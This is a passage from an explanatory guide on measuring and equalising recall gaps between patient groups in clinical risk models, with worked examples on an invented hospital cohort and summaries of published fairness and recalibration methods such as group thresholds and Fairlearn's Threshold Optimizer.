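Other outcomes are known only for patients who had a test. *Evaluating the potential impact of AI on urinary tract infection diagnosis* covers only emergency patients who had both a urinalysis and a urine culture, so it can't measure recall among infected people who weren't tested. The problem is worse when the model's flag prompts the test. Suppose the hospital tests every flagged patient, but only half of the cases the model misses in group A and a quarter of those it misses in group B. The records would then contain 720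 cases in A, 640 of them flagged, and 140 in B, 120 of them flagged. Recall would appear to be 89% in A and 86% in B, a gap of 3 points instead of the true 20, because the hospital tested a smaller share of the missed cases in B.

To correct this, the hospital can test a random sample of unflagged patients in each group and weight the results. If it tested a tenth of them, each case it found would count as ten. It would find only about eight of B's 80 missed cases, so its estimate of 60% would be rough, but still better than the precise estimate of 86%.

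Successful treatment distorts recall in the opposite direction. When a flagged patient gets extra support and avoids the readmission that the model predicted, the records show a false positive. If support prevented a third of the readmissions among B's 120 correctly flagged patients, 80 flagged and 80 unflagged cases would remain, and measured recall would fall from 60% to 50%. A group that benefits more from the programme could therefore appear worse served by the model. The cleanest data come from a period when the model produced scores but staff didn't see or act on them. (Measurements repeated after launch have to allow for this effect.)

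### An audit of 10.6 million discharges

An audit can have almost no sampling error and still leave it unclear which group the model serves worse. For *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) used 1.9 million hospital discharges from Maryland and 8.7 million from Florida, between 2016 and 2019. They tested two points-based scores, called LACE and HOSPITAL, and a statistical model from the federal agency that runs Medicare, both with its published weights and after retraining on local data. HOSPITAL lacked two of its usual blood tests. These are the results for Florida, with the published miss rates converted to recall:

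| Model | Recall, white / Black | False positive rate, white / Black | All errors, white / Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | 29% / 40% | 12% / 18% | 21% / 25% |
| HOSPITAL | 29% / 41% | 12% / 14% | 20% / 21% |
| Federal model, as published | 53% / 72% | 34% / 47% | 36% / 43% |
| Federal model, retrained | 59% / 72% | 30% / 38% | 32% / 36% |

Every model had lower recall for white patients but did worse for Black patients on false positives and total error rate. The same split appeared between richer and poorer patients, with lower recall for the richer group. A hospital that aimed only for equal recall would flag more white patients or fewer Black patients, even though Black patients had a higher readmission rate (17.1% against 13.9%) and more chronic illness.

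Wang and colleagues suspect that using readmission as the outcome is part of the explanation. White and richer patients may go to hospital more readily when their risk is low, which would make their readmissions hard to predict. Some Black and poorer patients may have needed to return but put off care, or went to a hospital in another state, which the data did not cover. A correct warning would then look like a false alarm in the records. Black patients were also more likely to use teaching hospitals, which may be better at preventing readmissions.

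These explanations are plausible, but the study could not test them. Inframarginality is a simpler explanation, since Black patients were at higher risk on average. Neither this audit nor a larger one of the same design could separate these causes.

The gap also varied between hospitals. It generally shrank as the share of Black patients rose, and in Florida hospitals where more than half the patients were Black, its direction reversed for LACE and HOSPITAL. A statewide result is therefore a poor guide to the gap in a particular hospital. A small gap also doesn't prove that care is good, because in Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, readmission rates were above average for both Black and white patients.

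### When group membership is missing or guessed

Hospitals often don't know which group a patient belongs to. Tran and colleagues dropped about 10% of otherwise eligible patients because their sex, race or ethnicity was missing. This is common, but the patients dropped may differ from those who remain. For instance, they may be poorer. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* cites an asthma study in which 41% of the poorest children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of better-off children. An audit should at least report recall for patients of unknown race as a separate group.

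Recorded race can also be wrong. Lu and colleagues cite studies showing that it often differs from the race patients report, and the clinicians they surveyed named poor demographic data among the main barriers to routine audits. Asking patients their race and explaining why the hospital wants to know is slow but gives the best data.

Some organisations estimate people's race instead. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. It works badly for some people, such as those who changed their surname after marrying someone of another race.

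Errors in guessing group membership can hide much of a recall gap even when they are equally common in both groups. Suppose the hospital guesses correctly for 90% of patients in each of groups A and B. The patients it labels B would then include 180 cases from B and 80 from A, because A is much larger. Measured recall would be 66% among patients labelled B and 79% among those labelled A, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to 13.

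The errors would carry over into the correction. A hospital that fitted a threshold to these labels would set it too high for B, because nearly a third of the patients labelled B are from A, where recall is already high. Even if it chose the right threshold, 0.12, a tenth of B's patients would still get the old one, so B's recall would reach 78% instead of 80%. The hospital would also give 800 patients in A a threshold meant for B, which would cause more false alarms.

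Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, tested how errors in group labels affect six correction methods, including the group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues. They deliberately mislabelled race in court records and sex in credit card data, varying label accuracy from 0% to 100%. With reasonably accurate labels, the corrected models were fairer than an uncorrected one and about as accurate. This is mildly encouraging, but the data were not clinical, and the fairness measure compared how often each group got a favourable prediction rather than recall.

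Overall accuracy is not enough to judge a method of guessing patients' groups. Wang and Singh cite earlier work in which several methods were between 82% and 85% accurate but mislabelled different people, which affected how well researchers could measure fairness. Before relying on guesses, a hospital should compare them with patients' own answers in a sample, separately for each group and for people with and without the condition.

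### Combined groups such as Black women

A model can have equal recall by race and by sex but still have lower recall for Black women than for Black men or white women. For example, suppose each of these groups and white men has 100 cases, with recall of 60% for Black women and white men and 80% for Black men and white women. Recall is then 70% for Black patients, white patients, women and men, so measuring it separately by race and by sex would not reveal the 20-point difference.

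In *Intersectional Consequences for Marginal Fairness in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues study the same problem in models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. "Marginal" fairness means fairness across one characteristic at a time, such as race or sex, and "intersectional" refers to combinations of characteristics. A hospital that sets thresholds by race alone can equalise recall between Black and white patients and still have lower recall for Black women than for Black men.

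Admission is a problematic outcome for such a study because it depends on a doctor's decision as well as the patient's need. In *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025), Black children had lower odds of admission than white children whom staff had judged equally urgent (odds ratio 0.86). As when cost is used as a proxy for need, equal recall for admissions would not guarantee equal recall for illness.

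The Stanford audit shows how quickly patient counts shrink when recall is measured by subgroup. Among cancer inpatients, Epic's model flagged 28 of the 105 whom doctors considered at high risk of dying within a year. It flagged only 2 of the 22 Hispanic or Latino patients with race recorded as "Other" (none of the 13 men and 2 of the 9 women). The low recall across all 22 is a reason to investigate. The difference between the men and women is much weaker evidence, because two flags assigned at random among the 22 would both go to women about 16% of the time. Some people were also counted more than once because they returned to hospital, so there may have been fewer than 13 men.

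Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows how to calculate how extreme a result must be in a group of a given size to count as evidence of a disparity. For example, if recall elsewhere is 60%, a model with the same recall in a group of three cases would miss all three 6.4% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so even missing every case would not count as evidence of a disparity.

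Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. The invented hospital's 1,000 cases would average 25 per combination, and at that size a recall of 60% would have an interval of about plus or minus 19 points. The hospital should therefore choose a few combinations in advance, where there is a clinical reason for concern or an earlier finding to check, and study them by pooling several years of data or joining with other hospitals.

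Statisticians can also use shrinkage, which pulls a small group's estimate towards the average or towards similar groups, most strongly when there are few cases. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) suggests it for very small groups. In the paper's simulations of a different measure, simple 95% intervals contained the true value only 91.4% of the time with 10 patients. Shrinkage makes extreme estimates less likely, but it can also hide a real failure in a group that is unlike the others. The hospital should publish the raw counts beside the adjusted figures, and have a clinician read the charts of the missed cases when there are only a handful.

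## Setting a separate threshold for each group

The most direct way to equalise recall is to choose the recall the hospital wants and find the threshold that produces it in each group. An analyst can do this in a spreadsheet. Lowering one shared threshold would be simpler and would find more of group B's cases, but it would also find more of group A's and might not close the gap. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which tests fairness adjustments on early-warning systems for students, found that retuning a single threshold from about 0.50 to between 0.39 and 0.46 changed the results only modestly.

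### Finding the thresholds

The analyst repeats these steps for each group:

1. Take the group's patients from the fitting sample and keep only those who had the condition.
2. Sort them from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Multiply the number of cases by the target recall and round up.
4. Count down the list to that case. Its score is the group's threshold.

Group B has 200 cases, so a recall target of 80% puts the threshold at the score of the 160th case, counting down from the highest score. In the invented cohort, that score is 0.12. The calculation uses only patients with the condition, but the analyst needs the others afterwards to count false alarms. If the next cases have the same score as the 160th, the threshold flags them too, and recall exceeds the target. This is common with points-based scores, which take only a few values.

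The threshold is an estimate, and a rough one in a small group. If the analyst fits it on 100 cases and aims for 80% recall, its recall in a very large number of new patients could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. With 20 cases, the range is 56% to 91%. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* gave each demographic group its own threshold in a model that predicts death in hospital. The new thresholds made little difference in fairly large groups. In small ones, such as patients under 30, they made performance worse on the test data, probably because they fitted chance features of a small sample.

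### Choosing the common recall

Matching the recall of the better-served group is the natural choice, because nobody in that group loses a flag. In the cohort, this gives both groups 80% recall. The threshold for A stays at 0.20, and the threshold for B is 0.12.

The hospital could instead bring both groups to the whole population's recall of 76%. It would find 32 more cases in B and 32 fewer in A, so the total would stay at 760. The gain and the loss always cancel, apart from rounding, because the population's recall is the total number of cases found divided by the total number of cases. The hospital would have to tell A's patients that it will miss 32 cases it used to find.

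A third approach is to search for the common recall that does best on an overall measure. The table shows four candidates. The new thresholds and counts are invented, like the rest of the cohort. As before, each false alarm reduces net benefit by a quarter of what a found case adds.

| Rule | Threshold in A / B | Cases found | False alarms | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 0.20 / 0.20 | 760 | 1,260 | 85.0% | 445 |
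| 80% recall in both | 0.20 / 0.12 | 800 | 1,476 | 83.2% | 431 |
| 76% recall in both | 0.23 / 0.14 | 760 | 1,304 | 84.6% | 434 |
| 70% recall in both | 0.27 / 0.16 | 700 | 1,092 | 86.1% | 427 |
| 60% recall in both | 0.35 / 0.20 | 600 | 820 | 87.8% | 395 |

Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing the common recall because it keeps rising as recall falls. Flagging nobody would be more accurate than any row of the table, and recall would be equal across groups, at zero. Software set to find the most accurate common recall may therefore produce a tool that finds hardly any cases. Net benefit is highest at a recall of about 76%, but all four candidates have a lower net benefit than the shared threshold.

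The difference between 431 and 434 is too small to base the choice on. Most hospitals would probably find 80% easier to defend, because it leaves group A no worse off.

### Shifting the scores instead

Some record systems allow only one threshold, but the hospital can get the same flags by leaving it at 0.20 and raising the scores in group B. Adding 0.08 to each score would put a patient who scores 0.95 above 1, so statisticians work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the score.

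The log-odds of 0.20 are −1.386 and the log-odds of 0.12 are −1.992, a difference of 0.606. If the hospital adds 0.606 to the log-odds of everyone in B and converts the result back to a probability, a patient who scored 0.12 will score 0.20. The shift keeps patients in B in the same order, so the shared threshold of 0.20 flags the same patients as a group threshold of 0.12 would on the original scores.

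| Original score in B | Score after the shift |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 12% | 20% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 65% |

Hardt and colleagues describe the same equivalence with two artificial scores that differ by a fixed amount within each group. A shared threshold on one score gives the same decisions as separate group thresholds on the other. Any other transformation also works if it keeps B's patients in the same order and maps a score of 0.12 to 0.20.

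Lowering the threshold for B and raising B's scores flag the same patients, but raising the scores also changes the number that staff see. A displayed 20% then means a 12% risk in B and a 20% risk in A, so a doctor who reads the number as a probability will overestimate the risk in B. A nurse who works down a list sorted by score will also reach some of B's patients earlier, which would not happen if only the threshold changed. If the software allows it, the hospital should change the threshold for the flag and leave the displayed score alone.

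Digumarthi, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *Preoperative prediction model for risk of readmission after total joint replacement surgery*, rescaled the scores more drastically. Their model predicts which patients of Novant Health, a hospital group in the south-eastern United States, will need more care than planned after a joint replacement. They divided each score by the threshold for the patient's group and then converted the ratio x to x / (x + 1). Patients exactly at the threshold therefore get an adjusted score of 50%, whatever their group. This makes patients comparable across groups, but staff who see the adjusted score should know that it is no longer a probability and that only about 16% of these operations led to more care than planned.

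### The ROC curves behind the method

The 2016 paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro put group thresholds on a mathematical footing. It uses ROC curves, which plot recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A high threshold gives a point near the bottom left, where the model flags almost nobody, and a low threshold gives a point near the top right. Each group has its own curve. These are some of the points on the two curves in the invented cohort:

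| Recall | False positive rate in A | False positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 11.4% | 15.2% |
| 76% | 13.4% | 19.0% |
| 80% | 15.0% | 22.0% |

Equal opportunity requires both groups to have the same recall, which is the height of a point on the ROC curve. A horizontal line at the chosen recall crosses each group's curve at the point that gives that group's threshold. If the curves have no jumps, one fixed threshold per group is enough to match the groups at any recall.

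To choose among the lines, the hospital puts a cost on each kind of error and adds up the total for both groups:

missed cases × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

Hardt and colleagues show that, as the line moves up, this total falls to a single lowest point and then rises. Ternary search can therefore find the lowest point. It tries two values of recall, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats until the range is very narrow. If a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm, the search in the invented cohort would end near 76% recall, where net benefit was highest.

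Equalised odds is much harder to meet, because both groups need the same recall and the same false positive rate, and so the same point. In the cohort, A's curve lies above B's at every recall in the table. If it does so all the way along, the curves meet only where the model flags nobody or everybody. No pair of useful fixed thresholds can then satisfy the criterion. (There is a lucky exception. If the two curves coincide but reach each point at different thresholds, group thresholds can equalise both rates.)

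The paper's solution is to add randomness to the decision. By choosing between thresholds at random, or ignoring the score for some patients, a hospital can move a group to any point between its ROC curve and the diagonal line that represents flagging patients at random. Both groups can reach only the points below both curves, so at any false positive rate their shared recall can be no higher than the lower curve. *Post-processing Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, says this can mean artificially lowering performance for the best-off group.

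Suppose the hospital wants A to match B at 80% recall and a 22% false positive rate. It could ignore the score for 10.8% of A's patients and flag four-fifths of those at random. A's recall would stay at 80%, but its false positive rate would rise from 15% to 22%, adding 504 false alarms in A with no benefit to B. It is hard to see why a hospital would do this, which is a good reason to prefer equal opportunity when missed cases are the main concern.

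The method also works when the hospital receives flags but not scores, though much less well. To raise B's recall from 60% to 80%, the hospital would have to flag half of B's unflagged patients at random. That would find the same 40 extra cases as the lower threshold, but with 810 extra false alarms instead of 216. A hospital that buys a model should insist on getting the scores.

Hardt and colleagues also proved that if a score is close to the best prediction the data allow, thresholds derived from it perform nearly as well as the best rule of any kind that meets the criterion. Cruz and Hardt (2023) found the same in practice in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, where none of the more elaborate methods they tried on American survey data beat group thresholds on the most accurate model. They did not test images or text.

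### Mixing two thresholds at random

Chance can also enter when the aim is only equal recall. Suppose B's score is so coarse that recall jumps from 60% at one threshold to 80% at the next, and the hospital wants 75%. It can apply the lower threshold to a random 75% of patients and the higher one to the rest:

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%

The draw matters only for patients who score between the two thresholds, because the model flags everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one. If the thresholds were 0.12 and 0.20, 256 patients in B would score between them. The model would flag about 192 of these patients, including 30 of the 40 with the condition.

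When the score has finer steps, a fixed threshold does at least as well as the lottery. In the cohort, a fixed threshold of 0.14 finds 152 of group B's cases with 342 false alarms. The lottery finds 150 with the same number of false alarms, because it does not flag some patients who score 0.19 but flags others who score 0.13.

A hospital can usually avoid randomising decisions by accepting a small gap between groups. Cruz and Hardt show how to find the best thresholds when recall and false positive rates may differ between groups by up to a chosen tolerance. This is a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that free software solves quickly. In their example of equalised odds, exact equality required randomisation, but allowing a gap of 5 percentage points, which few hospitals could measure anyway, removed the need for it.

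Digumarthi and colleagues dropped the randomisation because they wanted a patient to get the same prediction every time the model ran. Their software had produced two thresholds for each group, each with a weight, and they used the weighted average as the group's single threshold. In the example above, this gives 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.14, and a recall of 76% instead of 75%. The result will not always be this close to the target. They were also aiming for equalised odds, which fixed thresholds often can't achieve. A hospital that uses this method therefore has to check the error rates afterwards, as they did.

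### Can a clinic decide by lot?

Clinical trials also assign treatments by chance, but they do so when doctors don't know which treatment is better. Here the hospital believes that a patient who scores 0.19 is at higher risk than one who scores 0.13, yet a random draw may lead it to flag only the second. The doctor would then have to explain to the first patient that they weren't flagged because of that draw.

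There is a serious case for lotteries in other circumstances. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's argument that when not everyone with a claim to something can have it, a lottery respects the claims of those who go without, because each of them had a chance. If a clinic has 50 appointments for 100 patients with nearly the same score, drawing lots seems at least as fair as ranking them by the third decimal place of their scores.

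That argument does not carry over to a lottery whose only purpose is to make two percentages match. In the example of mixed thresholds, the 64 patients who lose the draw don't lose it to anyone. The hospital could have flagged them and chose not to, in order to hit 75%. (It may have had too few staff, but then the reason for the lottery is scarcity, and Broome's argument applies.)

A lottery also fails in practice if the model scores patients repeatedly. Suppose a sepsis model runs every hour, and a patient whose score falls between the two thresholds has a 75% chance of being flagged each time. After three hours, the chance that she has been flagged at least once is 98%. The lower threshold in effect becomes the threshold for everyone, and recall rises towards 80%.

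The hospital could prevent this by drawing a random number only once per admission, or by deriving each patient's number from her record number so that it never changes. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies how to turn randomised rules into fixed ones, and reports that an earlier construction preserved the overall rates but typically gave similar people very different predictions. Using the record number would still make the decision arbitrary for the patient who scores 0.19.

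When a clinical flag is meant to equalise recall, a fixed threshold for each group that leaves a small gap in recall seems better than choosing at random which patients with a tied score to flag. If the score is too coarse to keep the gap small, a nurse could review those patients' charts, so that the choice would be based on at least some information.

### Filling a fixed number of places

Separate thresholds are awkward when a programme has room for only k patients, because nobody knows in advance how many people they will flag. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, used a procedure that fixes the total number flagged. One programme they studied, a mental health service in Johnson County, Kansas, could reach out to 500 people at risk of going to jail.

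The analyst starts with past patients whose outcomes are known and sorts each group by score, from highest to lowest. For each patient, the analyst calculates the percentage of her group's cases that score at least as high as she does. If group A has 800 cases and 400 of them score at least as high as a certain patient in A, her number is 50%. The analyst then merges the groups into one list, ordered by this percentage from lowest to highest, and takes the first k people. Recall is level across the groups for any k, because each group's cases are added at the same pace.

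The analyst counts how many of the k patients came from each group and uses these counts as quotas. For the next set of patients, whose outcomes are still unknown, the hospital fills each quota with the group's highest scorers and breaks ties at random.

In the invented cohort, the shared threshold produces 2,020 flags, 1,720 in A and 300 in B. If the nurses can handle no more than that, the procedure allocates about 1,540 flags to A and 480 to B, which makes recall about 75% in both groups. The programme then finds roughly 750 cases instead of 760, with 40 fewer in A and 30 more in B.

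Quotas handle score drift better than thresholds. When a change in the laboratory's equipment pushes every score up by a tenth, thresholds flag too many patients, but quotas still select k. However, quotas don't adjust to changes in the mix of patients. If twice as many of next year's patients come from B, 480 places will be too few to keep recall equal. Quotas also need a complete list of patients to rank, so they suit a monthly outreach programme but not an emergency department, where patients arrive one at a time.

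This method, too, equalises recall less reliably for small groups. When Rodolfa and colleagues applied their quotas to later periods in Johnson County, the ratio of recall between white and Black people stayed close to one. The ratio between white and Hispanic people varied considerably more. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the population in each period.

### The population-sensitivity rule

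A hospital may not want to change the threshold for a group that the model serves well. In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) designed a rule for that situation called Population Sensitivity-Guided Threshold Adjustment (sensitivity is another name for recall). They had primary care screening in mind, where they considered a missed case of depression worse than a false alarm because a clinician who sees the patient can correct a false alarm.

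The rule first calculates recall for the whole population in the training data. It then gives each disadvantaged group the threshold that brings its recall up to that figure. Every other group keeps a default threshold of 0.5, which the user can change. The rule works with any number of groups. It is also designed to keep the adjusted groups' false positive rates from rising much above that of the whole population.

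In the invented cohort, the rule would lower B's threshold to 0.14 and raise its recall to 76%. A would stay at 80%, leaving a gap of 4 points. The size of the remaining gap depends on the sizes of the groups. If A had 200 cases and B had 800, the population's recall would be 64%, and raising B's recall to that level would leave a gap of 16 points. The rule therefore raises recall most for small groups, but these are also the groups for which it is hardest to fit a reliable threshold, as the researchers acknowledge.

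Group B's false positive rate would rise to 19%, compared with 14% in the whole population before the change, and someone would have to decide whether that is still acceptable. Keeping the default threshold of 0.5 would push group A's recall below 60% in this hospital, where staff act on a score of 0.20. It is safer to fit the rule on patients the model was not trained on, because a model usually performs better on the patients it learned from.

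### Threshold Optimizer

The most convenient implementation of the 2016 method is Threshold Optimizer, part of the free Python toolkit Fairlearn. It tries a grid of values for the common recall, finds the threshold or mixture of two thresholds that each group needs to reach each value, and keeps the value with the best overall result. Several of its default settings are wrong for a hospital that wants equal recall.

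| Setting | What it controls | For equal recall |
|---|---|---|
| `constraints` | The rate to equalise | Choose true positive rate parity; the default equalises the share of each group that the model flags |
| `objective` | The overall measure to maximise | Avoid the default, accuracy, when the condition is rare |
| `prefit` | Whether to leave the model as it is | Switch on, because the tool otherwise retrains the model |
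| `predict_method` | Which output of the model to use | Choose probabilities; before version 0.10 the default was the model's yes-or-no answers |
| `tol` | The largest gap to allow | Available since version 0.13.0, but not for equalised odds |
| `grid_size` | How many values of recall to try | The default of 1,000 is plenty |
| `flip` | Whether the tool may flag low scores instead of high ones | Leave off |

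The tool doesn't offer net benefit as an objective. The usual substitute is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of healthy patients left unflagged. At a prevalence of 10%, balanced accuracy counts one found case as worth nine false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.10. In the invented hospital, maximising it would therefore lead to a higher common recall than the clinicians' own valuation would. The tool can also maximise recall, but doing so subject to equal recall leads to flagging everybody. An analyst who already knows the target recall can skip the tool and set the thresholds by counting down the sorted list.

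In an example from Fairlearn's guide, the tool equalises recall between women and men when predicting hospital readmission of patients with diabetes. For women, it randomly applies a threshold of 0.110 about 63% of the time and 0.096 about 37% of the time, so a woman who scores 0.10 is flagged in about 37% of runs. For men, the threshold is 0.104 in nearly every case.

In a second example, the tool applies equalised odds to racial groups. For 44.5% of Asian patients, it flags about half at random, regardless of their scores. It does this because the model worked better for Asian patients than for the other groups. According to the guide, this amounts to levelling down, and random predictions are unacceptable in some settings.

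Setting `random_state` fixes the random numbers, which makes a run repeatable. But if the hospital scores patients one at a time, each patient gets the first number in the same sequence, so the random decision rule becomes an unintended fixed threshold.

### What the hospital needs when a patient arrives

Whichever of these methods the hospital chooses, it needs every new patient's group to apply it.

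| Method | Needed for each new patient |
|---|---|
| Group thresholds | Score and group |
| Score shift | Score and group |
| Quotas for k places | Score and group of everyone on the list |
| Population-sensitivity rule | Score and group |
| Threshold Optimizer | Score (or the data the model uses to calculate it), group and usually a random number |

Separate thresholds require the patient's group to be known when the model produces a score, whereas an audit can wait for missing data or leave some patients out. In an emergency department, the model may score a patient before anyone has asked about her race, so the hospital has to decide in advance which threshold applies to her. The shared threshold is the obvious fallback, but it leaves the recall gap in place for patients in group B whose group is not recorded. If enough cases have no recorded group, the analyst can fit a separate threshold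 for them. It is also worth testing how the software handles a group that was not in the data used to set the thresholds, because silently leaving those patients unflagged would do more harm than the original gap.

Using separate thresholds requires the record to place each patient in exactly one group. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, object to building a separate model for each race because racial categories are neither clear-cut nor mutually exclusive. The same objection applies to separate thresholds. If a patient has one parent from each group, her flag may depend on which group a clerk recorded, and it may change if she later corrects the record. A hospital that sets thresholds by both race and sex needs one for every combination, with enough cases to fit each.

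Group thresholds can only be applied if each patient's group is known. Even when the group is on record, the law may restrict its use, and some hospitals will not want race in the calculation at all. At least one other post-processing method, Multiaccuracy Boost, looks for patterns in a model's errors and corrects the scores without using patients' group membership. It is included in the 2025 comparison by Dang and colleagues.

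## Other ways to adjust a model's output

Setting a separate threshold for each patient group equalises recall directly. Most of the alternatives also have another aim, such as keeping the scores calibrated or helping groups that nobody specified in advance, and several don't equalise recall at the decision threshold. A method's name can be misleading, so a hospital should check what the method equalises before installing it.

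### Calibrated equalised odds

Raising group B's scores until 0.12 became 0.20 closed the gap, but the scores were no longer accurate as probabilities. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) describes an adjustment that keeps scores calibrated in each group. Earlier work had proved that, when prevalence differs between groups, only a perfect model can be calibrated in each group and also meet equalised odds. The adjustment therefore equalises only one kind of error, or one weighted sum of the two kinds.

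Their false negative rate doesn't involve a threshold. It is the average of 1 minus the score among patients who have the condition, so equalising it means giving true cases the same average score in both groups. The algorithm leaves the worse-served group alone. In the better-served group, here A, it picks patients at random and replaces their scores with the group's prevalence. The share of patients it picks is

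(average score of cases in A − average score of cases in B) / (average score of cases in A − prevalence in A)

Suppose the true cases in the invented cohort score 0.35 on average in A and 0.30 in B. Prevalence is 0.10, so the share of A's patients whose scores must be replaced is (0.35 − 0.30) / (0.35 − 0.10), or 20%. The software gives 1,600 of A's 8,000 patients a score of 0.10, whatever the model predicted for them. About 160 of them have the condition, so the scores are still calibrated, and the average score of A's true cases falls to 0.30, the same as B's.

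None of those 1,600 patients now reaches the threshold of 0.20. The hospital finds 512 cases in A instead of 640 and raises 864 false alarms instead of 1,080. Recall in A falls from 80% to 64%, while group B gains nothing. Net benefit falls by 128 − 54 = 74, about five times the loss from lowering B's threshold to 0.12. A 4-point gap in recall remains, because equal average scores don't imply equal recall. With a threshold of 0.05, the model would flag all 1,600 of those patients, and recall in A would rise.

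Pleiss and colleagues raise the main objections to their own method. It helps nobody in the worse-served group, and it withholds information from randomly chosen patients. They also prove that no other calibrated adjustment can achieve the same equality with fewer errors unless the model is improved.

The method cannot always equalise the groups. If prevalence in A were 35%, giving every patient in A the group average would still leave its cases with a mean score of 0.35, above the 0.30 in B. The same problem arose in an attempt to equalise false positives in American criminal records. In heart disease data on 906 adults, the method did little harm, but only because the weighted errors for middle-aged and older people were already almost equal.

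In their depression study, Dang and colleagues set the method to equalise false negative rates because they cared more about recall than precision. That priority is sensible for screening, but a hospital with the same priority has to measure recall at its own threshold afterwards.

Calibrated scores can sometimes give equal recall at a shared threshold. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives the exact conditions under which calibrated scores can produce equal error rates at one threshold, and an algorithm for finding the most accurate such score. A simpler method, which equalises only recall, is to give patients in neighbouring score ranges the same score. In group B, 300 patients score at least 0.20, including 120 cases, and another 256 score between 0.12 and 0.20, including 40 cases. If the hospital gives all 556 patients a score of 160 / 556 = 28.8%, that score is calibrated,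 all of them pass the shared threshold, and recall is 80%.

This method flags the same patients as a group threshold of 0.12, including the 216 extra false alarms. Its scores are still technically calibrated, but the doctor can no longer tell a patient who scored 0.70 from one who scored 0.13.

### Reject option classification

In many automated systems, a "reject option" means that the software passes an uncertain case to a person instead of deciding it. *Post-processing Algorithms* describes a 2012 fairness method that adapts this idea, on the assumption that bias mostly affects ambiguous decisions. For scores within a band around the threshold, the method gives everyone in the disadvantaged group the favourable decision and everyone in the other group the unfavourable one. It applies the threshold as usual to all other scores.

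If the favourable decision is a flag, this is the same as giving B a threshold at the bottom of the band and A a threshold at the top. The width of the band therefore sets the whole effect. These figures fill in a few more points of the invented cohort:

| Band | Recall in A | Recall in B | Gap (A − B) | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 760 |
| 0.17 to 0.23 | 76% | 68% | 8 points | 744 |
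| 0.15 to 0.25 | 73% | 73% | 0 | 730 |
| 0.12 to 0.28 | 69% | 80% | −11 points | 712 |

A band of 0.05 on either side closes the recall gap, and a wider one reverses it. With the 0.05 band, the model finds 26 more cases in group B and 56 fewer in group A. Because the band extends equally in both directions, A's threshold rises whenever B's falls, even if the hospital could handle more flags. The two thresholds also imply that finding one case is worth about 5.7 false alarms in B and three in A. A committee that chooses this band should be ready to defend those values.

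The textbook version has two features that don't suit a hospital. It centres the band on 0.5, so with a band from 0.3 to 0.7, patients in B who score between 0.20 and 0.30 would lose the flag they now get. It also aims to give the favourable decision to an equal share of each group.

The chapter's example shows how much this second point matters. At first, the model selects all six citizens and one of the four non-citizens. A band from 0.3 to 0.7 changes this to four citizens and three non-citizens. Recall starts at 100% in both groups, but the band lowers it to 80% for citizens and lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%. In their comparison of seven methods, Dang and colleagues instead chose the band by its effect on the recall gap, and a hospital should do the same.

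They also describe how flipping decisions by sex can open a gap by race as a side effect. It helps white women who score inside the band and takes the favourable decision away from non-white men in the same band.

The reject option in its original sense may serve a clinic better. A nurse could review the charts of everyone in the band, in both groups, and decide with more information than the score contains. This takes staff time and doesn't guarantee equal recall, but it doesn't require removing flags from patients in group A.

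### Recalibration within each group

If a score of 12% means a 12% risk in one group and a 20% risk in another, the obvious fix is to correct the scores until each one means the same risk in every group. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) calls this condition calibration by group. Pleiss and colleagues point out that without it, people have a reason to take race into account when they interpret a score.

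The analyst fits a correction for each group on patients whose outcomes are known. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b. Applied to log-odds, it is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

In Platt scaling, the number a moves all the scores up or down, and b spreads them out or pulls them together. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises. It sorts patients by score, and wherever a higher-scoring batch has a lower proportion of cases than the batch below, it merges the two and assigns both their combined proportion. This can correct irregular patterns that Platt scaling misses, but it needs more data. In a group with few cases, it may reduce the score to a few distinct values.

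The shift of 0.606 that the hospital could use to equalise recall has the same form as Platt scaling with a = 0.606 and b = 1. The difference lies in how the analyst chooses the numbers. The earlier shift was whatever made recall equal, while recalibration uses whatever makes the scores agree with observed frequencies. What happens to the recall gap depends on how the scores were wrong:

- If patients in B who score 0.12 really have a 20% risk, recalibration raises their scores to 0.20. Recall in B rises to 80% and the gap closes. Net benefit rises too, because the newly flagged patients have risks above the threshold.
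- If B's scores are already right, the gap stays. This is roughly the position in the invented cohort, where 15.6% of B's patients who score between 0.12 and 0.20 have the condition.
- If B's scores are too high, so that 0.20 really means a risk of 12%, recalibration takes flags away from B and widens the gap. Correcting scores in A that were too low would also widen it.

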